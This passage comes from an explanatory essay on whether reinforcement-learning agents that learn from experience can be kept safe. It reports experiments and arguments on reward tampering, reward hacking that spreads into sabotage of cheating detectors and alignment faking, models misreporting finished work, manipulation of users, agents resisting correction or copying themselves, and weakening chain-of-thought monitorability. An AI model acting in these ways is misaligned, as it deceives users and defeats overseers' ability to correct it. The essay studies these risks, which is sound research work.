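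5. By default, therefore, such an agent will be indifferent to people. It will cooperate for as long as cooperating brings the most reward.

Byrnes illustrates the first premise by imagining seeing a man queue for ice cream. An agent that sees this learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless it already wants ice cream. The argument holds when the agent only watches, because a better prediction doesn't change the reward.

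But the health assistant also acts and gets rewards, and temporal-difference learning gives value to whatever regularly comes before a reward. If cheerful messages from the user tend to precede good sleep readings, the assistant may come to value cheerful messages. It can therefore acquire motives that concern people without necessarily caring about them, since getting a cheerful message may be easier than making someone healthy.

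Byrnes also rejects the idea that an agent rewarded for cooperating in the 95% of situations where cooperation benefits it will keep cooperating in the other 5%. He thinks people expect this because humans value following norms partly for its own sake. Whether a trained network would keep cooperating is an empirical question. Goal misgeneralisation could in principle help people here by preserving a habit of cooperation that no longer benefits the agent. Byrnes accepts that it might offset specification gaming but sees no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

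The second premise rests on how pretraining works. Text gives a language model direct examples of what to write, but a person watching a skateboarder or an infant hearing speech gets no examples of the muscle commands involved. People also copy others only when they want to, and someone who despises the skateboarder may become less likely to take up skateboarding. A pretrained model imitates whatever is in its training text, including liars and bullies. It therefore learns a range of characters, and developers try to select a helpful one.

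The third premise applies fully to Ineffable's plan, which excludes human data, but only partly to a language model that later goes through some reinforcement learning. An agent that began as a language model and then learned from its own stream for years would be somewhere in between, and nobody knows how long it would keep the habits it learned from human data.

The fourth premise partly reflects ignorance, since Byrnes says nobody knows how the brain's reward function makes kindness feel good. He is trying to find out, and he thinks some combination of reward and training environment would probably produce a capable agent that cares about people. One possible objection is that agents trained together, as Ineffable plans, might learn to cooperate because uncooperative agents lose their partners. On Byrnes's account, this would only teach them when cooperation benefits them. He points out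 that European settlers could have profited from trade with Native Americans, but often found it more profitable to take their land.

The harm an indifferent agent could cause depends on what it can do. Byrnes describes an assistant that forces its user to exercise on pain of death, and a Spanish tutor that copies itself to earn or steal money, which it could spend on teachers or on bribing the examiner. An assistant that can only send messages could do none of this. Byrnes argues convincingly that rewards such as step counts and exam results won't by themselves produce concern for people. He gives less support for his claim that if any powerful agent of this kind seems nice, it is almost certainly pretending.

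Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered. Sutton generally focuses more on incentives than on motives. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he argued in June 2025 for changing the world AIs live in so that cooperating is the rational choice. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether people's fear of AIs that "don't even exist yet" reflects the AIs or the people. Byrnes replied that Sutton himself predicts in his essay how future agents will behave by reasoning about their algorithms, and that others can do the same for their motives. Sutton's approach could work even if Byrnes is right about indifference, but only while people can make cooperation more rewarding than the alternatives.

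### The delusion box

The theoretical case for expecting reward tampering predates the 2025 proposal. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, including its reward, before receiving them. The paper studies an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and plans perfectly, which no real computer could do.

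Suppose the agent believes with probability P that it has such a box. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent expects an average of r̄ if the box exists but it doesn't use it. If it uses a real box, it can give itself a reward of 1 every time, so the expected reward from using the box is at least P. The expected reward from leaving it alone is at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

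P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the figure is 91%. A higher expected reward without the box delays its use but doesn't prevent it.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. An agent whose fixed goal is defined by what it observes would use the box to show itself evidence of success. An agent that tries to predict its observations would use it to produce a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because it would learn nothing about the world from observations it had written itself. This counts in favour of Sutton's idea of rewarding an agent for understanding its environment better. But he would add this reward to the agent's main one, and the main one would still give the agent a reason to tamper.

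They then let the environment change or delete the agent's program. An agent that uses the box already receives the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only if its program is changed or deleted. In the special case they analysed, the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive.

Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes, as a remedy, defining the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations. (*Wireheading* means stimulating one's own reward directly, as rats did in a 1954 experiment with electrodes in their brains.) With such a goal, the health assistant would aim for a fit user, and false readings would bring it no closer. This requires an accurate model, and if the model is learned, somebody also has to identify which part of it represents a fit user.

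### How an agent might discover tampering for itself

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must work out where its reward comes from. In an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, they imagine a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is, and a camera that passes this number to the agent as its reward. All the agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will then try to control what the camera sees.

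The health assistant could test in the same way whether its reward follows the user's steps or the wristband's count. Suppose it gives the second hypothesis a 10% chance. It could suggest that she leave the wristband on a running washing machine for an afternoon, which would lose it 1 point of reward. If the reward does follow the count, repeating the trick will bring an extra 0.5 points every day from then on. With γ = 0.999 per day, those extra points are worth about 500, so the expected gain is about 50, far more than the point lost. With γ = 0.5, they are worth only 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.05 and the assistant would not run the test.

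The general argument depends on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), Cohen discussed how each could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It might form none about the source of its reward, if it isn't trying to maximise reward |
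| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of learning | Developers might make it very cautious, or keep it close to imitating people |
| It has no strong initial bias against the idea that reward comes from the sensor | An agent that has only ever seen chess boards might simply assume that reward comes from winning |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | With a short planning horizon, even a small cost outweighs the benefit |
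| With enough possible actions, it can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out | Developers might isolate it physically, along with its human operator |
| It can beat a weaker opponent whenever winning is possible | AI might never become that capable |

Cohen thought the second, third and fourth assumptions were most likely to fail for a substantial share of advanced agents. The 2025 proposal makes the third and fourth more likely to hold. Its agents act in the physical world, where sensors are part of what they must understand, and they pursue goals over months or years. They also keep learning, and Cohen notes that an agent that has stopped learning can't carry out the experiment. The argument applies much less well to a language model with fixed weights that answers one question at a time.

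Tampering alone would only make an agent useless. Cohen and his colleagues think the agent would also be dangerous, because it could always use more energy to protect its camera from people and even asteroids. People would lose a contest for that energy. This step relies heavily on the last two assumptions, and on the agent never settling for a reward that is secure enough.

### Does an agent trained on reward seek reward?

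The first assumption is the one that Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges. Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. In a simple *policy gradient* algorithm, the update after an action is

θ := θ + α × R × ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's weights, R is the total reward that followed, and ∇ ln π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make action a more likely in state s. The reward only determines how strongly training reinforces what the agent has just done. The formula doesn't require the policy to represent the reward or aim for it.

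Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when it puts rubbish in a bin. Training reinforces whatever led it to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, training has never reinforced pressing it. A more sophisticated robot might understand that pressing the button would change its motives, so that it would stop clearing up rubbish. If it has learned to pursue clearing up rubbish, that gives it a reason not to press the button.

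Turner and Byrnes both cite people who refuse addictive drugs. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person hasn't taken it yet, so they decide based on the other things they have learned to value. Byrnes also mentions alcoholics who take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward function.

Cohen replied that people are weak evidence because reinforcement isn't the only source of their motives. Evolution also gave them instincts, some of which may protect them from such shortcuts. He also described an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do more of it. An agent that has learned this strategy might apply it elsewhere, including to the button.

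For the agents that Silver and Sutton describe, much depends on how they plan. Turner limited the argument in 2023 to algorithms without a world model. A comment on the post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objects that programs like AlphaGo contain a search that maximises reward directly. A planner like MuZero scores a possible future as

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γⁿV(sₙ)

where each r̂ is a reward predicted by its model and V(sₙ) is the value of the situation at the end. If the model correctly predicts that editing the heart-rate records would bring high rewards, the search will favour editing them, even if the agent has never done it. If the agent instead judges the whole plan by its value function, and edited records have never come before a reward, it may pass over the plan as a person passes over a drug. Silver and Sutton don't specify their design closely enough to settle this.

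Sutton's Dyna agent earned an exploration bonus for actions it hadn't tried recently. With enough time, such a bonus could lead an agent to edit the records once, and the high reward that followed would then reinforce the action. Turner answers that a sensible agent won't try everything, and that designers should keep the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

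Even if Turner is right, specification gaming remains a problem. An agent that has come to value a high step count for its own sake doesn't care about the reward signal, but it still has a reason to use the paint shaker.

### Experiments on learned cheating

Anthropic tested directly for reward tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). Researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering the user to altering a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model changed the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. The low rate fits Turner's view that training on reward doesn't readily produce an agent that seeks the reward itself, but the experiment shows that less serious cheating can occasionally lead to tampering.

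A larger effect appeared in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. The experiment had three main steps:

1. Researchers took a pretrained model and trained it further on invented documents that described ways to cheat at programming tasks. One was to end a test program early with the code that signals success.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming environments that Anthropic had used to train its products, choosing ones that they knew a model could cheat.
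3. They tested its behaviour in situations that had nothing to do with those tasks.

At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its behaviour became worse in general. When researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they simply asked about its goals, in about half of its responses it reasoned about how to appear safe while hiding its real aims. Nobody had trained it to do either. Ordinary RLHF then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

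Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The model had probably learned from human writing that people who break rules by cheating tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so reinforcing forbidden cheating would have reinforced those other traits too. Permitted cheating didn't imply those traits, so training would have reinforced them less.

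OpenAI's results were more mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning was also more likely to sabotage human oversight. The researchers separately trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating. Like a version that hadn't seen the examples, it gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but an internal feature that they associate with toxic characters became more active. Learning to cheat therefore doesn't always lead to other visible misbehaviour, but the change in this feature suggests that characters learned in pretraining are involved when it does.

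The reward in Anthropic's experiment came from running software tests, so it was grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense. The model still learned to get a passing result without doing the work. Better measurement makes this kind of cheating harder, but grounding the reward isn't enough to prevent it.

Publicly released models have cheated in ordinary use as well. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often skipped the hardest parts, reported that they had finished, and wrote summaries that misled other AI models reviewing the work. When the researcher asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually admitted at once that they hadn't. Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 in this respect.

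The post calls this *apparent-success-seeking* and attributes it mainly to faulty rewards for work that is hard to check. It describes a mix of habits that were rewarded in training, with no sign of a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. This is one person's account of unusually demanding use, and newer models have replaced both versions. The researcher gave a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on tasks of similar difficulty, but expected it to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work.

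A finished model may receive no reward while in use. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* therefore distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from cheating on a user's task. Fixing the reward addresses the first problem directly, but a model that learns to cheat in training can keep doing so afterwards. Silver and Sutton's agents would still receive rewards while working for users, so they could do both at once. A cheat that an agent discovered with one user could be rewarded immediately and become more frequent.

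### Agents without pretraining

Some of these results apply more clearly than others to an agent that learns from scratch. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation certainly apply, because researchers first observed both in agents that had never read any text. Byrnes mentions an example of specification gaming in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled to score points, catching fire along the way, instead of finishing the course. Langosco and colleagues' agent, which showed goal misgeneralisation, also learned from scratch.

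Simple agents can learn to corrupt their own observations too. In DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues placed agents in a small garden where the reward depended on how many tomatoes appeared to be watered. Standing on one square made every tomato look watered, much as Ring and Orseau's delusion box lets an agent alter what it observes. Agents trained with two standard algorithms learned to use that square by trial and error, without needing a theory of where their reward came from. This supports Turner's account of how training works, but it also shows that an agent can learn to tamper without any prior interest in reward.

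The spread from cheating to sabotage probably depends on pretraining. An agent that has never read about cheating has no reason to associate a trick in a programming test with hostility to its developers, so it might learn only that narrow trick. For the same reason, telling it that cheating was acceptable would mean nothing to it, and it would have no helpful character for developers to bring out.

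Experiments on language models therefore can't settle whether Byrnes is right about the strict version of the proposal. They show that reinforcement can weaken inherited good behaviour, but not how an agent would behave if it had never inherited any. Researchers have trained agents from scratch mostly in games and simple simulations, where there is nobody for the agent to care about. A direct test would put a capable agent of this kind among real or simulated people whom it could help or harm without affecting its reward.

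## Would correcting the reward as the agent learns keep it safe?

People might be able to correct such an agent as it learns, even if nobody can predict what goals it will develop. Silver and Sutton count this among the safety benefits of learning from experience. An agent that keeps learning could adapt when a pandemic or a hardware fault changes its circumstances, whereas a fixed system would carry on as before. It could also detect when its behaviour worries or upsets people, and adjust.

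The agent's reward could change too. Silver and Sutton give the example of the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In their two-level scheme, where users' feedback adjusts the agent's reward, signs of human concern would change the reward before the machine had used up the Earth's resources. Managers already do something similar with people, and may revise a sales target after finding that staff are gaming it or wearing themselves out. Silver and Sutton say only that trial and error can *often* correct a bad reward, and that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

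On Google DeepMind's podcast in April 2025, the presenter, Hannah Fry, pointed out to Silver that an agent could minimise someone's resting heart rate by bringing it to zero. Silver replied, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, that the person could say they were starting to feel uncomfortable, and the system would then switch to a different combination of measurements. Its overall goal would be to support human well-being. He didn't claim to have the answers and thought that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

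The scheme has an advantage over a reward that never changes. In the earlier fitness example, one bad rating made the assistant replace exhausting evening walks with short morning workouts. But that user noticed the problem quickly, and the assistant did nothing to stop her from reporting it.

### Byrnes's two objections

Byrnes interprets the scheme as two buttons, "good" and "bad", that train a small learning system inside the reward function to weight perhaps 100 measurements, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. He says he may have misread the brief description. He calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" and objects that choosing among them doesn't help if every one is dangerous. For example, rewarding steps could give a powerful agent a reason to force its user to exercise, and rewarding sleep could give it a reason to drug her. Adding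 the two rewards together would leave both reasons in place.

An assistant that can only send messages can't do such things, so some weights will be clearly better than others and feedback can help find them. Silver and Sutton's reward network could also take in the user's conversations and learn to penalise coercion, which a weighted sum of measurements can't do. Byrnes answers that the network would have to learn this from some kind of feedback, which the agent could then game.

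His other objection concerns how developers fix reinforcement learning agents today. They train an agent, and if it misbehaves, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For the boat that circled to score points, they might add rewards for passing waypoints along the course. Byrnes thinks this loop will keep working for a while. In 2025 he expected it to fix the dishonesty of reasoning models very soon, but later models still overstated what they had done.

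He expects the loop to fail once an agent can plan around it. An agent that expects its developers to change its reward can prepare by behaving well while they watch or by copying itself to another computer. In the essay's paperclip example, people can see the harm growing. An agent that foresaw their objections could make a modest number of paperclips until nobody could stop it.

Whether an agent has a reason to do this depends on how it values the future. In the fitness example, the original weights gave the evening walks a reward of 0.50 and the morning workouts 0.38. Suppose the assistant knows that a bad rating will make it switch to the workouts. If it judges the future by its present weights, the switch lowers its reward by 0.12 each month, so it has a reason to discourage the rating. If it instead aims for the reward it will receive under its later weights, it has no reason to protect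 the present ones, but it does have a reason to steer the user towards weights that are easy to satisfy.

In the comments on Byrnes's post, a reader suggested that gaming the reward would hold agents back. An agent that wrote convincing but worthless research papers would be no use to anyone, so companies would have to solve the problem before agents became powerful. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which an agent's owner presses a reward button only after a billion dollars has arrived in the bank and the owner has checked how the agent earned it. Until the agent can seize the button, it has to do real work for its reward, so the owner can get rich without solving the problem. This is a good reply for tasks whose results people can eventually check, but it assumes an agent that can learn from very rare rewards in a complicated world, and Byrnes says nobody has yet invented an algorithm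 that can do this.

### What a user's approval selects

Feedback can also go wrong when the agent has no plan to evade correction. Suppose the health assistant can either help its user honestly or pressure her by flattering her and making her feel guilty about low ratings.

| | Real benefit | User's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pressure on the user | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The upper level of the scheme is optimized for approval, so it selects weights that produce pressure. Approval rises by 0.25 while the real benefit falls by 0.60. More ratings of the same kind would only confirm this choice of weights.

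Suppose a doctor who has no contact with the assistant measures the benefit every few months, and the reward gives this measurement a weight of *w* and the user's approval a weight of 1 − *w*. Honest help scores 0.70 whatever *w* is, and pressure scores 0.95 − 0.85*w*, so honest help scores higher if *w* is more than about 0.29. With equal weights, the scores are 0.70 and 0.525. But the assistant must not be able to influence the measurement. If it can raise the doctor's figure for a pressured user from 0.10 to more than 0.45, perhaps by coaching her before the appointment, pressure again scores higher at equal weights.

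In simulations, language models have learned to manipulate users in this way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small model that its developers had already given safety training and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

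In another task, the model gave therapy-like advice, and the researchers made only 2% of its users gullible. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving the others appropriate advice. With the numbers in the table, pressure on 2% of users would raise average approval from 0.700 to 0.705 and lower average benefit from 0.700 to 0.688. This harm would be easy to miss in an independent measure unless someone looked at individual users.

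Silver and Sutton could reply that the booking users gave their ratings too early. A user who reached the airport without a ticket would rate the assistant differently, and that later rating would teach it not to lie. But waiting for consequences doesn't always help. In a third task, simulated users acted on harmful advice, enjoyed the immediate result, and then rated the model's later messages more highly. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic, and the experiments involved no real users.

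They also tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

### Rewarding one approved step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent cheating that takes several steps, even if nobody can detect it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of counting later rewards, MONA trains the agent to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

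immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

The simplest experiment took place on a grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box and then deliver both. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and helps only by letting the agent deliver the second box. MONA gives the blocking move no credit for that later reward, and the agent trained with it delivered one box as intended.

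The researchers also trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks with two steps each. In the first task, it wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, which had to pass those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

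In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA model didn't, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

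The hidden signals returned when the approval depended on results. In this version, a frozen model finished each task, and the approval for the first step depended on how good its decision was. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a step looks sensible before its results are known. Silver and Sutton want to move away from this kind of human prejudgement, and the drawback they fear is real. In 2016, AlphaGo, which Silver helped to build, played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move.

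Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could mostly detect and correct those systems' cheating. MONA also doesn't stop cheating that takes a single step, such as one flattering message. In the health example, it would help only if the overseer were someone less easily flattered than the user.

Developers can compromise by counting rewards a limited number of steps ahead. In the grid experiment, looking further ahead made cheating more likely, but it also helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's estimates were poor. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that truly general agents will probably need long-term goals, but he thinks this is bad news.

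### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Another approach treats feedback as evidence about what the user wants, and the agent can't change what she wants by influencing what she says. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child would get a reward of 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child asks the mother. The child has learned nothing from her answer and has only picked the easier goal.

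They call such a process *riggable* because the agent's actions change which reward it expects to end up with. Preventing this isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its side loses. The program is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process isn't riggable, but it will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

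The process is safer if it is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control. One method is to use the reward the agent would have learned if it had followed some default behaviour. The health assistant would then have to estimate what its user would have said if it had never tried to influence her.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game with a fixed goal, played by a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, and the robot learns about it from what the person does.

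In one example, the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. With θ at 0.49, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, if she were working alone. But the robot might then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's, so she does better when her choices also teach the robot what she values.

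A robot in this game gains nothing by pressuring the person into a false answer, because its reward depends on what she really wants. In practice, it would need an accurate model of how people behave under pressure, or it could mistake a frightened person's approval for sincere approval.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, applied the idea to shutdown. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the health assistant has devised a training plan. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the plan is worth +1 to the user and a 20% chance that it is worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. If the user always judges correctly, she will allow the plan only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.8 on average. The paper proved that waiting is never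 worse when the person is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real users make mistakes. If this user decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.8 − 1.2*e*, and the assistant will wait only if *e* is below one third. After more experience, it might be 99% sure that the plan is good. Going ahead is then worth 0.97 and waiting is worth 0.99 − 1.01*e*, so it will wait only if she is wrong less than 2% of the time.

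The paper gives an exact condition for a robot whose belief about the action's value *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot will wait if and only if

σ² × E[π′(U)] > |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and E[π′(U)] is the average rate at which this probability rises with *U*. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² shrinks and the robot has less reason to wait.

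This is a serious weakness in an agent that learns from one user for years, since it may stop deferring to her simply because it knows her well. Sometimes it would be right to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. The danger is that the agent could be confident and wrong if the possibilities it considers don't include what the user really wants. Designers can't avoid this by making the agent very unsure of everything, because then it would be of little use.

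The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her goal. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather more evidence and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI has no incentive to defer if it observes everything the human observes. A health assistant with access to its user's wristband and messages would observe more of what she does than a chatbot would, though it couldn't feel the pain in her knee. Giving the human more information, or the AI less, can even make the AI less likely to defer.

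*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that an agent also needs incomplete preferences, meaning it doesn't rank every pair of options. A single numerical reward ranks every pair, so this remedy would require changing the reward in the 2025 proposal as well as how the agent learns it.

### Designing the reward function

Developers would still have to decide what to reward. In December 2025, Byrnes called for a research field on this question in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change in the reward can transform the result. For example, AlphaZero would have become superb at losing if its developers had rewarded that instead of winning.

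Developers can punish only the lies they detect. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from a successful lie and loses 10 if someone catches it. Lying gains points on average if the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 11. The agent can avoid the penalty by lying less or by telling lies that are harder to detect, and the reward doesn't favour honesty over concealment.

In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls rewards *behaviorist* if they depend only on visible actions and their results. He argues that such rewards would eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate. Nearly all the signals Silver and Sutton suggest, such as step counts and exam results, are behaviorist. Human social drives seem to work differently, since people can feel proud just by imagining how a friend would react. An artificial version would have to base part of the reward on what the agent is thinking.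 Curiosity bonuses already do something like this, because they depend on the agent's own predictions.

Byrnes also considers limiting how much rewards can keep changing an agent's desires, so that it doesn't learn to exploit every flaw in the reward function. But if its desires stop changing too early, the agent may keep whatever desires it happened to learn first. His posts make a good case for the research, but they offer nothing a developer could use now. He has no finished design, and he accepts that a suitable reward function may not exist.

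### Which errors can people repair?

Gradual correction works best when the harm builds up slowly and somebody notices it. The table applies this to a health assistant that also runs errands for its user.

| Error | Could later feedback repair it? |
|---|---|
| Evening walks exhaust the user | Yes, once she complains |
| The assistant tells a nurse on night shifts to go to bed at ten | Yes, after some bad nights |
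| It claims to have booked a flight when it hasn't | It could stop the lying but not recover the missed flight |
| Its training plan ruins a knee | It could change the plan but not heal the knee |
| It flatters a user who enjoys flattery | Only with a measure other than her approval |
| It makes her afraid to complain | Only if someone else notices |
| It takes control of its own reward or copies itself elsewhere | Perhaps not at all |

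Silver and Sutton's claim is sound for the first two errors, and a weak assistant will probably make many like them. The last three are harder to correct because they interfere with the feedback.

A developer could let an agent learn by trial and error where mistakes are reversible, and require approval before any action that can't be undone. Silver and Sutton want agents to be free to discover new strategies, and this would keep much of that freedom. But people would have to recognise the irreversible actions beforehand, and an agent that finds new strategies may also find irreversible actions that nobody anticipated.

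## Would people still be able to understand and stop it?

People can approve irreversible actions beforehand only if they can tell what an agent is about to do. Silver and Sutton concede that an agent pursuing distant goals on its own gives people fewer chances to intervene, so they want "a high bar of trust and responsibility". They also accept that AI systems may become harder to interpret as they move away from human data and human ways of thinking.

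Developers already can't read everything an agent does. A health assistant that sends three messages a day is easy to follow, but one that also runs errands might click, search and run code thousands of times a day. Developers therefore often use another AI system to review the agent's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell from such evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

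### Why written reasoning helps

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. For harder problems, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, as a person makes notes while doing difficult mathematics. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) calls these notes a scratchpad. If a model can carry out 100 steps in a row for each token and a plan needs 1,000, the model has to pass its results through the scratchpad at least nine times.

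In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see an opportunity to catch misbehavior by reading the reasoning that models write out. Sabotaging a project without getting caught probably takes a lot of planning, so a model would have to write some of its plan down. Models also tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks, but they don't need to and could stop.

People can usually understand a reasoning model's notes because pretraining on human text teaches the model to use words in their ordinary senses. The notes can also reveal misconduct, and models that were about to cheat have written "Let's hack" in them. Developers usually reward a model for its final answer and not for its notes, so training has put little pressure on it to keep incriminating thoughts out of them.

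Suppose the health assistant is planning to make its user afraid to complain. Each message might look like ordinary encouragement, but a monitor that could read the plan might block the first message.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail. A model may write down only the innocent part of its reasoning, and some dangerous actions need little thought.

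### What makes reasoning harder to read

In RLHF, nearly all of a model's training signal comes from text that people wrote or judged. Reinforcement learning on results rewards any reasoning that leads to the right answer, whether or not people can read it. Korbak and colleagues warn that models may drift away from legible English as developers use more of this training, and the model in DeepSeek's R1 project had already mixed languages. Models that reason in hidden states could leave no written reasoning at all. Researchers have partly decoded such reasoning in a small model trained on mathematics, but larger models may be much harder to decode.

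Developers could reward a model for readable, harmless-looking reasoning, but it might then leave out whatever they penalise. Users can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. If the health assistant's reasoning is visible to a user, it may affect her satisfaction, and her satisfaction adjusts the reward in Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme. The assistant could gradually learn to write reasoning she likes to read. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about showing reasoning to users, partly because of this kind of pressure.

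In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. That November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported less reassuring results on two abilities that make a model harder to monitor. Models with a lower pretraining loss were better at solving problems without writing anything down, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

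Silver and Sutton's proposal relies on reinforcement learning and on data that agents generate, so these results support their warning about interpretability. But ordinary progress in predicting text also lowers pretraining loss, so developers can't preserve monitorability just by staying with human data.

AISI's tests point the same way. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported several of their results:

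- Without writing down its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
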